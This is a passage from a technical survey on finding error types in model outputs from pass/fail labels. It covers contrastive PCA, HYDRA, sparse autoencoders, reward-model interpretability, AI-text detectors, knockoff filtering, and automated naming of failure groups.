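Carlsson and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to recognise the groups in new images and replaced the network's answer with the group's true digit. Accuracy on noisy digits rose from 41.1% to 60.5%, but this test used the same digits that had formed the groups, with new noise added. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on held-out images, about half of which were clean. If the whole gain came from the noisy half, accuracy on that half rose by about 13 points. The groups are therefore recognisable, but a classifier trained directly on noisy digits might do just as well without them.

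### Subtracting what passes and fails share

Passing answers vary in topic, length and style too, so they show which variation has little to do with errors. Contrastive PCA uses them as a background to subtract. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions with high variance in one dataset and low variance in another. With fails as the target and passes as the background, the method finds the unit vector v that maximises

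vᵀ (C_fail − α C_pass) v

Here C_fail and C_pass are the covariance matrices of the two sets, and α sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. The solutions are the top eigenvectors of C_fail − α C_pass.

Suppose one direction in the representation reflects topic, with a variance of 9 among both fails and passes. Another reflects an error, with a variance of 4 among fails and 1 among passes. A third contains only a little noise, with a variance of 0.1 among both.

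| α | Topic | Error | Noise | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PCA) | 9 | 4 | 0.1 | Topic |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Error |
| 10 | −81 | −6 | −0.9 | Noise |

In this example, the method picks the error for any α between 0.625 and about 4.3. Nobody knows the right range in advance, so Abid and colleagues try 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000, group the values that give similar results, and show the user a plot for each of a few groups.

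In one test, the target was 5,000 images of a 0 or a 1 over a photograph of grass. Ordinary PCA picked up variation in the grass. Using other grass photographs as the background, with α set to 2, separated the zeros from the ones. Photographs of bicycles or sky worked about as well, so the background doesn't have to match exactly. In another test, the target was protein measurements from mice that had received electric shocks. Some of the mice had Down syndrome, and ordinary PCA didn't separate them from the others. Using untreated mice as the background mostly separated the two groups, although the method had no labels for the syndrome.

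Fails and passes are less well matched if some topics are harder than others. If the variance of topic were 14 among fails and 9 among passes, α = 1 would leave 5 for topic and 3 for the error, so the method would pick topic again. Comparing fails and passes on the same problems reduces this risk. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) extends the method to subtract several backgrounds at once, so passes on different topics could each serve as a background. Errors that the test misses add error variance to the passes, so the method subtracts part of the variance it is meant to find.

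Contrastive PCA also finds a different direction from the SVM. It centres each dataset on its own average, so an error present in every failure has no variance and the method misses it. If an error is either present (1) or absent (0) and occurs in a share p of the failures, its variance is p(1 − p). In the invented example, that gives 0.25 for wrong units, 0.24 for slips and 0.16 for dropped conditions, but a type found in 1% of failures would have only 0.01. The method therefore tends to overlook rare types.

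The contrastive method is better at separating common error types. Every failed answer has at least one error, so those without a wrong unit are more likely to contain a slip than those with one. If each type had its own direction in the representation and topic were fully subtracted, the first contrastive component would put answers with only a wrong unit at one end and answers with only a slip at the other.

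### Several boundaries at once

HYDRA, a method from brain imaging, replaces the single boundary with several. It is usually used to find subtypes of a disease from scans labelled only as patient or healthy control, which resembles finding error types from fails and passes. The controls lie inside a region enclosed by several flat boundaries, or hyperplanes, which makes the region an intersection of half-spaces. Each patient should lie beyond at least one hyperplane.

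The algorithm assigns each patient to the hyperplane that the patient lies furthest beyond, then refits each hyperplane to separate its own patients from the controls, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. *Probing the clinical and brain structural boundaries* applied HYDRA to patients with bipolar disorder or major depression without giving it the diagnoses. The study included age and sex as covariates because ordinary clustering can easily pick up such differences instead of the disease. For failed answers, topic and length could serve as the covariates.

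HYDRA could use the hidden layer of the two-unit network to place one boundary halfway towards the wrong-unit errors and another halfway towards the slips. Each answer would then have two scores, which separate the error types in a way the SVM's single decision value does not.

| Answer | Score for wrong units | Score for slips |
|---|---|---|
| No error | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong unit | 1 | −1 |
| Slip | −1 | 1 |
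| Both | 1 | 1 |

Researchers can also apply the boundaries to new cases without refitting them. *Psychosis brain subtypes validated in first-episode cohorts and related to illness remission* used two boundaries learned from people with chronic schizophrenia to score people in their first episode of psychosis. A person received the label for the first subgroup only if the first score was positive and the second was negative. A researcher could score failures from a newer version of a language model in the same way to see whether the old error types still occur.

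However, HYDRA can split failures that belong together. If unit errors were the only type, two hyperplanes would still fit the data, and one might tilt towards problems about trains and the other towards problems about recipes. These studies also use brain measurements that researchers chose beforehand, so they don't show how well HYDRA would work on an error classifier's representation.

### Choosing the number of groups

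*Probing the clinical and brain structural boundaries* lists not needing the number of clusters in advance as an advantage of HYDRA. In practice, researchers run it with several numbers and choose one afterwards. *Connectome Gradient‐Based Subtyping of Major Depressive Disorder* tried 2 to 10 groups and chose the number that gave the most consistent results, measured by the adjusted Rand index. On this index, 0 means two groupings agree only as much as chance would produce, and 1 means they are identical. The study then repeated the clustering on 100 random samples of 80% of the participants. Such a check can rule out a grouping that depends on a few cases, but a split by topic, such as trains versus recipes, might also be stable.

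Another common criterion is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points ranges from −1 to 1. In the t-SNE example, it is 0.67 for the original data and 0.04 after the distances are changed. Both can produce the same map, so the score should be computed from the representation rather than the map.

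*DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana, 2026) groups the failures of simulated robots to decide which new demonstrations to request from an expert. It describes the start of each failure by six numbers, including the position of the object and its distance from the robot's hand. It then tries two to six groups and keeps the number with the highest silhouette score. With fewer than four failures, each one becomes its own group. Because the silhouette score needs at least two groups, this way of choosing the number can never put all the failures in one group. If all 300 failed answers in the invented example had dropped a condition, it would still split them into two or more types.

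Khanal and colleagues tested whether the groups were useful. When they requested demonstrations for the single worst failure instead of choosing a group first, the robots' success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points on average. That comparison covers only three of the ten settings, with one run of the altered method in each. The groups may help simply by spreading the demonstrations over different positions, which they could do without matching real error types.

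A language model can also choose the number of groups. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, one model writes an explanation for each robot failure, and another sorts the explanations into groups and chooses how many to use. The second model repeats the sorting several times with differently worded instructions and then merges the results. The paper measures how well the groups cover eight expert-defined failure types by averaging the similarity between each expert type and its closest match. On 100 simulated kitchen failures, this coverage score was 1.0 for the merged groups and 0.90 for a single attempt.

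BERTopic, which clusters text embeddings, scored 0.63 on the same explanations. One of its four groups had keywords such as "bread", "slice" and "toaster", and another had "remote", "laptop" and "television". Even when every text describes a failure, clustering can group them by the objects involved. The comparison probably favors the language model, o4-mini, because it also judged the similarity to the expert types. The explanations were not always right. A language model judged that 76% of them agreed with the experts' reasons in simulation, and 57% on real robots.

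### Overlapping and unassigned failures

The number of clusters can differ from the number of error types even when the clustering works perfectly. In the two-unit network, answers with only wrong units, answers with only slips and answers with both form three clusters, although there are only two error types. GEORGE treats such combinations as separate subclasses by design.

Patients can have overlapping conditions too. *AI-based dimensional neuroimaging system for characterizing heterogeneity in brain structure and function* describes a plan to use HYDRA on depression. Some patients are expected to show several brain signatures at once, so the plan is to place each patient along every dimension. Similarly, if answers had separate scores for wrong units and slips, the 30 answers with both errors would count towards both types.

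Some failures fit no group. About half of the failed programs in Shi and colleagues' study were in none of the clusters the instructor read, and the groups in *Fibres of Failure* covered only about 62% of the noisy digits. The unassigned failures may still belong to a known type. Shi and colleagues found that their clusters left out some students who had the same misconceptions, so cluster size is a poor estimate of how common an error is.

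The minimum group size also affects which failures are grouped. If only six answers had dropped a condition, DBSCAN with a minimum of 3 could still find them, but a minimum of 15, as in *Fibres of Failure*, would exclude them. A lower minimum produces more accidental groups. DISEIL has no category for unassigned failures, so an unusual failure either joins a group where it doesn't belong or forms a small group of its own.

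Scores along several directions make it easier to search the remaining failures for other error types. If a failed answer scores negative for both wrong units and slips, neither type explains the failure. In the invented example, all 60 answers with a dropped condition should score negative for both. A researcher could compare these 60 with the passes again, leaving out the 240 other failures, whose larger number might otherwise hide what the 60 have in common.

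## Reading error types from sparse features

Clustering has to put an answer with both a wrong unit and an arithmetic slip into one group, or create a new group for the combination. A sum describes such an answer more naturally. Suppose a layer of the error classifier adds up one vector for the topic and one for each error. An answer about a train that contains both errors then has the representation

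h = train + wrong unit + slip

With ten topics and three error types, this layer can produce 80 combinations, because each topic can occur with any subset of the errors. Clustering might treat all 80 as separate groups, but they are all sums of just 13 vectors, one for each topic and error type. A method that recovered these vectors could ignore the topic and count the 30 answers with both errors in the invented example towards both error types. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover such vectors without labels for what they represent.

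### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the form that most recent work uses. An encoder turns the representation x into a list of features z, and a decoder turns the features into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the approximation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant.

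The list z is usually longer than x, so without a further restriction the network could copy its input in a way that nobody could interpret. One restriction is a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and a larger λ pushes more features to zero. Alternatively, the encoder can use a top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. Both restrictions assume that a dataset may involve thousands of concepts while any one text involves only a few.

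Using one feature per error doesn't always give the lowest penalty. In the two-unit network, answers with both errors lie at (1, 1). Describing them with one feature for wrong units and one for slips gives a penalty of 1λ + 1λ = 2λ. If all directions have length 1, a third feature pointing at (1, 1) would describe them with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare features may therefore learn "both errors" as a separate feature, much as clustering would have done.

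### From features to candidate error types

To look for error types, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Collect representations of many outputs, either one per output or one per word.
2. Train the autoencoder on them. This step doesn't use the verdicts.
3. If there is one representation per word, pool each feature over the output to get a single value.
4. Select the features that predict failure.
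5. Read the outputs, or the places in them, where each selected feature is strongest, and compare them with outputs where it is zero.

Training a sparse autoencoder often requires more data than an evaluation provides. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained one autoencoder on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and another on 153,000 computer science abstracts. A researcher with only 1,000 answers would probably have to use an autoencoder already trained on other text, and it may have no feature for the errors in question.

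Max pooling suits errors that occupy a word or two, but it also tends to give longer outputs higher values. If a feature fires by accident on one word in 1,000, it will be active in about 10% of 100-word answers and 39% of 500-word answers. A meaningless feature can then predict failure because failed answers tend to be longer.

A simple way to select features is to compare how often each one is active in fails and in passes. The table shows this comparison for the invented example, assuming that each of the three error types has a feature that detects it perfectly and that a fourth feature detects long answers. Long answers made up 200 of the 300 fails and 140 of the 700 passes.

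| Feature | Active in fails | Active in passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Long answer | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Arithmetic slip | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Dropped condition | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

The "long answer" shortcut ranks second, ahead of two real error types. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features after accounting for properties the researcher specifies. If length were one of them, the "long answer" feature would add almost nothing to the prediction and would not be selected. This only works for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

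### Which network supplies the representations

Researchers can apply the same steps to three networks, but the features show different things in each. Only features from the trained error classifier show what it learned from the verdicts, including its shortcuts. If the classifier stopped representing an error type during training, its features will probably lack that type.

A general embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers for purposes such as search. It is not trained on the verdicts, so it may represent an error type that the error classifier dropped. However, such models mostly have to capture what a text is about, so they may represent "a problem about trains" much better than "km instead of m".

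The judged system's own representations show what happened inside it while it produced the output, so they might reveal a cause of an error that can't be seen in the text. They are unavailable when the judged system is a student, or a language model whose developer doesn't give access to its internals.

### Headlines, speeches and preferences

The best-known version of the procedure, HypotheSAEs, uses a general embedding model. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, selects features that predict a target such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe each one. One feature, "mentions being surprised or shocked", predicted more engagement with news headlines. Another, for mentions of food safety problems, predicted lower restaurant ratings. Movva and colleagues also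 used HypotheSAEs to look for differences between the parties' speeches in the US Congress.

The result on headlines resembles the discovery of an error type, since the label was a single outcome and nobody had marked surprise in the headlines. On synthetic datasets with known reference hypotheses, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 at least 0.06 higher than the baselines. But surprise and food safety are matters of content, which embeddings represent well, so these results are little evidence that the method would find errors that change one character in a long calculation.

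Reward models are closer to error classifiers. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and it learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, usually without any record of why. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

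Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. A feature that is equally strong in both answers cancels in the difference between their scores, so its weight gets no training signal from that pair. Comparing answers to the same question therefore removes much of the variation in topic, as a paired repair does.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on 50 million sequences of general web text, using representations from halfway through a Llama 3 model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, 192 of 65,536 features can be active at once. They then froze the encoder and trained the weights w and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 preference pairs. Training those layers changed the representations that enter the encoder, so the features depend on the preference data as well as the general text. Nothing in this second stage keeps the features easy to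 interpret.

The published examples of SARM's features are broad. One with a positive weight covers calculations and programming, and another covers ethical considerations such as privacy and respectful communication. Such features may help explain why the model scores one answer above another, but a person couldn't use "calculations and programming" to say what is wrong with an answer.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects features by the difference in frequency shown in the table above. It takes the 128 features with the largest difference toward preferred answers and the 128 with the largest difference toward rejected ones. On a test of truthfulness, it was more accurate than the four reward models in the comparison while training less than 1% as many parameters. The selected features, especially the 128 from rejected answers, are candidates for error types. Each feature's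 effect on the score is harder to determine than in SARM, because SparseRM measures how far the whole representation points in each of the 256 feature directions and passes the results through a small nonlinear network. An answer can have a nonzero value in a direction even if the corresponding feature is inactive.

Movva's group has extended its approach to cover preference data, with a method called WIMHF. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) object that all methods of this kind learn the autoencoder's features separately from the preferences, so the features may have nothing to do with what people prefer.

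### Detectors of AI-written text

One way to answer this objection is to train the autoencoder on a classifier that has already learned the labels. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, using a detector that predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Like a fail label, the label "AI-written" applies to the whole text and doesn't identify which pattern reveals that a model wrote it.

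They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to detect AI text, using 610,000 texts by people and 41 language models. They then adapted existing sparse autoencoders to the detector's representations at four layers, took each feature's highest value in a text, and kept only features with reliable automatic descriptions. They predicted the label from these features using a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. For comparison, they repeated the procedure on the original Gemma model. The table lists the AUC on texts from the same collection as the training data and on two collections of new material.

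| Classifier | Same collection | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Sparse features of the detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Sparse features of original Gemma, adapted autoencoder | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Sparse features of original Gemma, existing autoencoder | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

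The detector's sparse features preserved nearly all of its accuracy on familiar texts and reproduced its weakness on new ones. Features used to audit an error classifier should do both. Someone who mainly wants error types that hold up on new data may do better with features from the original model, although these had problems too. The most predictive ones from the existing autoencoder included HTML attributes and software licence text, which reflect where a text came from.

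Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on academic peer reviews, and every version was almost perfect. The features showed why the task was so easy. A double colon after a bold section heading appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The word "thorough" was typical of reviews by Llama (79,708 against 9,606), while "seem" or "seems" as an expression of opinion appeared in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI-written ones. A label with two values therefore yielded several separate, readable patterns. Whether the double colon is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of AI writing depends on whether it would also appear in other settings, which can't be determined from the features alone.

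To check that the features mattered, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. On the peer reviews, the effect on the detector's output correlated at 0.69 to 0.81 with the effect expected from the feature's weight and strength, compared with only 0.36 to 0.62 on the more varied texts. Error types will probably resemble the varied texts more than the peer reviews, since few errors are marked by distinctive punctuation.

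### Learning the parts together with the label

Wang and colleagues don't use a separate autoencoder. Their reward model contains several experts that each score the answer, and a router that weights those scores based on the question. They train the experts and router together on preference pairs. The training loss favours using few experts per question and all experts about equally overall, and it penalises correlation between the experts' scores.

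Researchers trained five experts on preferences from online forums without revealing which forum each question came from. The questions fell into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. An expert's purity is the share of its 50 most strongly routed questions that belong to its main category.

| Measure | Ordinary experts | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
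| Categories recovered | 67% | 100% |
| Expert's advantage in its own category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Accuracy on preferences | 72.9% | 70.2% |

The architecture and the data were the same in both cases, so the training objective made the difference. This suggests that an error classifier could also learn more clearly separated parts, with a modest loss of accuracy. However, the categories here are kinds of question, and the router doesn't see the answer, so it could never learn to send answers with wrong units to one expert and answers with slips to another. A version for error types would need to route on the answer as well, and to allow several experts at once, since a router that picks a single expert puts an answer with two errors in a single group, much as clustering does.

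### Error signatures inside the judged system

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) looked for errors inside the model being judged, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced some blocks of the model with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce a block's output from its input, using only a few active features. For each step of the model's reasoning, they drew a graph of which words and features influenced which others. They summarised each graph with statistics such as its density and number of active features, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether the step was correct.

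This method needed a label for every step, so it does not discover error types from pass-fail labels alone. A program checked the steps in two artificial tasks, Boolean logic and arithmetic, and a larger language model judged the steps in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data. The baseline is the best of several simpler methods.

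| Tested on | Baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

The signatures transferred poorly between tasks. In five of the six cases where the training and test tasks differed, the classifier did worse than the baseline, and twice it did worse than chance. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks produce distinct patterns of computation. A simpler possibility is that correct steps also differ between tasks. If a normal arithmetic step activates more features than a normal GSM8K step, a threshold learned on one will be wrong for the other even if the errors have the same cause.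 Measuring each statistic relative to correct steps in the same task would help separate the two explanations.

Even within a task, the signatures are far from reliable at detecting errors. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

Individual features reveal more about error types than the graph statistics do. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The researchers traced this step to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. "Multiplies before finishing the brackets" is an error type that a person could recognise elsewhere, and the intervention is evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake. But this was one of only two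 such cases (in the other, strengthening a weak feature corrected an error), so it's unknown how many of the model's failures have the same cause.

### Do sparse features lose too much?

An autoencoder's features can contain no more information than the representation they came from, and they usually contain less. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with sparse features among the options and once without. Sparse features were chosen on 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Sparse features also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. On eight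 tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

The results on AI text detection seem to contradict this, since sparse features of the original Gemma model generalized better to new texts than the fine-tuned detector did. But Dugan and colleagues don't report results for a linear probe on the original Gemma's representations. The advantage may come from leaving the model unchanged, in which case a linear probe would share it.

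Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that these 113 tasks don't test discovery, because the researcher names the concept beforehand and supplies labelled examples of it instead of having to find it. A plain probe trained on pass-fail verdicts gives one direction from pass to fail, while an autoencoder gives a list of candidate concepts to read.

The reply is convincing about the tool's purpose, but the autoencoder can still lose information. If it has no feature for dropped conditions, no one will find that error type by reading its features. We can check for this loss by comparing how well the sparse features and the full representation predict the verdict. In the detector study, the gap was 0.006 in AUC on familiar texts, so little was lost, although a rare error type could be missing even when the gap is small.

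Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a task closer to discovery, using sparse features to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets. They found some, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results. Anyone using sparse features to find error types should therefore also try a simpler method, such as reading the answers that a plain probe scores as most likely to fail.

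### Features that change from run to run

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features even when only their random starting weights differ. Larger autoencoders also tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so "wrong unit" might become "km instead of m" and "kg instead of g". If the features depend on an arbitrary choice, it's hard to argue that they are the judged system's real error types.

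Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that features vary but argue that a core set is stable. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a large fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder too small to learn all of these directions approximately learns the most common ones, and a larger one learns those and more. They tested this on two large text embedding models with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger size. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for directions found by PCA. Some broad features disappeared as the autoencoder grew and then returned at larger sizes.

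A shared core of features helps more with common error types than with rare ones. Every answer has a topic and a style, so these are likely to take up the first features. An error that occurs in only six of 1,000 answers would come late, among the features most likely to differ between runs. The theory also doesn't help when two errors always occur together, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

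### Choosing how many features can be active

The number of active features is a setting, but it can affect whether a sparse autoencoder learns the correct features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on artificial data made from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active features recovered the directions exactly. With only 5, it mixed directions that tended to occur together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct directions and the same limit, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features.

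The invented example shows how mixing error types in one feature can lower the reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder reads the hidden layer of the two-unit network with two features but can use only one per answer. If one feature points exactly at wrong units, (1, 0), and the other at slips, (0, 1), the autoencoder misses one error type in each of the 30 answers that have both, for a total squared error of 30. Tilting the slip feature partly towards wrong units, to about (0.29, 0.96), lowers the total to 20.9. Someone who reads the answers where this feature is strongest will see those 30 first and may describe the feature incorrectly.

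The direction of the mixing depends on the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that features mix positively if they tend to occur together and negatively if they tend to exclude each other. Among all 1,000 answers, slips occur in 20% of those with a wrong unit and 11% of the others. Among the 300 fails alone, slips occur in 20% of those with a wrong unit and 60% of the others, because a fail without a wrong unit must have some other error. With too few active features, an autoencoder trained on all the answers would tend to add some of the slip feature to its wrong-unit feature, while one trained only on fails would tend to subtract some.

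Setting the number of active features too high also mixes features, but in the experiments many of them remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. Starting high and reducing the number during training worked, while starting low and increasing it did not fully recover the correct features. The researchers find the right number without knowing the true directions by measuring how much the decoder's directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine between pairs. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the correct number. On Gemma 2 2B, the number chosen this way also gave the best results when probing for known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active features, which may also explain part of the poor results on the 113 tasks.

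### Knockoffs against false discoveries

Among thousands of features, some will predict failure by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to the pass-fail label, about 328 would still appear significant at the 1% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines features from sparse autoencoders with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. One such test, knockoffs, aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are unrelated to the label.

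A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the procedure generates it without looking at the verdicts, so it adds nothing to what the real features reveal about them. A regression then predicts the verdict from the real features and the copies together. Let βⱼ be the weight of feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight of its copy. Their difference is

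Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For a useless feature, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many useless features have large positive ones. The procedure selects all features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

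and q is the target rate. If 40 features lie above the threshold and 3 lie below its negative, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a target of 10%.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to film reviews labelled positive or negative. It took the 512 most active of 32,768 features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one random seed, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training reviews. The copies are generated as if the features followed bell-shaped distributions, but sparse features are often exactly zero, so the true false discovery rate could differ from 10%. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 features as noise, but a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because another feature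 carries the same information.

The method keeps only the most active features, which discards rare errors before the test begins. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% selects either no features or at least ten. If the invented example had exactly one good feature for each of its three error types and no other useful features, the procedure would normally select nothing. The target would have to be at least a third for those three features to pass on their own.

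Knockoffs also do not protect against shortcuts. A feature for long answers predicts failure in the invented data, so selecting it would count as a true discovery.

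## Naming the error types

A cluster or a sparse feature gives only a list of outputs, and someone still has to describe what they share. Any dozen answers share many properties, most of which have nothing to do with why the answers failed.

### From a group to a sentence

A careful procedure separates writing a description from applying it. The writer, who may be an expert or a language model, sees three kinds of output: members of the group, near misses (similar failures from outside the group), and matched passes (correct answers to the same or very similar problems). A reader then gets only the description and outputs the writer never saw, and decides which of those outputs the description fits.

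Suppose a method has grouped 12 of the 60 invented answers that dropped a condition. In one problem, a train travels for 2 hours, waits 15 minutes at a station and travels for another hour. The model gives the journey time as 3 hours instead of 3 hours 15 minutes, and the other 11 answers contain the same mistake. The table shows how many answers each candidate description fits.

| Candidate description | Members (12) | Near misses (12) | Matched passes (12) |
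|---|---|---|---|
| The question is about trains | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| The journey time is wrong | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The answer omits the waiting time | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A writer who sees only the 12 members has no reason to reject the description "questions about trains". The matched passes rule it out, because the model also answers many questions about trains correctly. They don't rule out "the journey time is wrong", which is true of every member and no pass. The near misses rule out that description, because the journey time is wrong in them too, even though the model included the wait and made an arithmetic slip instead.

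The reader may then find an answer about baking that ignores the 30 minutes the dough has to rest. "Omits the waiting time" may not strictly apply. The writer could broaden it to "omits a stated period of time", or to "omits a condition stated in the problem", which would also cover an answer that ignores a discount. How broad the description should be depends on how it will be used, so the verdicts can't determine it. For example, an instruction to add up every duration would help with trains and dough but not with discounts.

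### Passes or other failures as the contrast

Two related methods from 2026 automate this procedure, but they compare failures with different things. *ProbeLLM* compares them with passes. For each failure, a language model first describes how the answer differs from the reference answer. An embedding model turns the problem and this description into one list of numbers, and HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, groups these lists. The writer, also a language model, receives about three failures from the centre of a group and several from its edge. Each failure from the edge is paired with the nearest problem that the judged system answered correctly. For example, a failed train problem with a wait would ideally be paired with another one that the system got right.

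This contrast shows the writer where the failures stop, but the procedure then uses the description without requiring a reader to accept it. The procedure also leaves many failures unnamed as noise, between 32% and 51% of them for the five models with reported figures.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents and compares failures with other failures. A language model explains each failed run in four parts: the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered the error, and the action that would have corrected it. The method embeds these explanations and subtracts their average to remove the similarity that comes from all of them describing failed agents. It then links pairs of failures that are very similar and uses a language model to judge the doubtful pairs.

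If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, links alone can group A with C even when the two have little in common. To prevent this, the method splits a group unless the average similarity among its members exceeds the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. Removing this rule reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 of the 961 failures.

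A language model then writes a description of the group, and a judge checks it against every member and the 15 most similar failures outside the group. The description must fit all the members and none of the outsiders, or the group stays unnamed. In the train example, this test would reject "the journey time is wrong". It would also reject "questions about trains", but only because some of the outsiders are about trains too. If all the outsiders had been about recipes, the judge would have accepted that description, and only a comparison with matched passes could have shown that it names a topic rather than an error. The two methods' contrasts are therefore complementary, and using both would add little work.

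### How good the descriptions are

Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. They formed 565 groups and gave 536 of them an accepted description. The descriptions are specific; one covers agents that keep researching until the run ends and never create the requested file. A standard list of eight categories would put this under "incomplete", which held 264 of the 961 failures in one comparison. The new method spread those 264 over 163 groups.

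The groups average only 2.2 failures each, and the largest contains 15. The paper's definition of a failure mode requires only one supporting failure, and a description of a single failure only has to fit that failure and exclude 15 others. Stricter margins make the groups even smaller. At the strictest setting the researchers tried, only 38 of 665 groups contained more than one failure. Many of the 536 descriptions probably describe individual failures accurately, but an error type has to recur.

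To test the descriptions on new cases, the researchers withheld a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. A language model assigned the withheld failures to groups using only the group descriptions, then compared each one with the group's first member to check whether the two had the same cause. The model judged that they did in 88.5% of the assignments. This figure excludes failures that matched no description, and the same model made and checked the assignments.

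Human readers provide better evidence, although there were only two. Each saw 30 failures, once with the assigned description and once with a similar description from another group. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives.

A description can also match its failures but be wrong about their cause, because it is based on a language model's explanations. Huang and colleagues tested 94 of these explanations, each on at least three new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the setting, such as the subject or the file format. The same error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for 20 explanations and in none for 48. Some of the 48 may still be correct, because an agent doesn't behave identically every time, but a convincing explanation of one failed run isn't enough to establish an error type.

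### Choosing the words first

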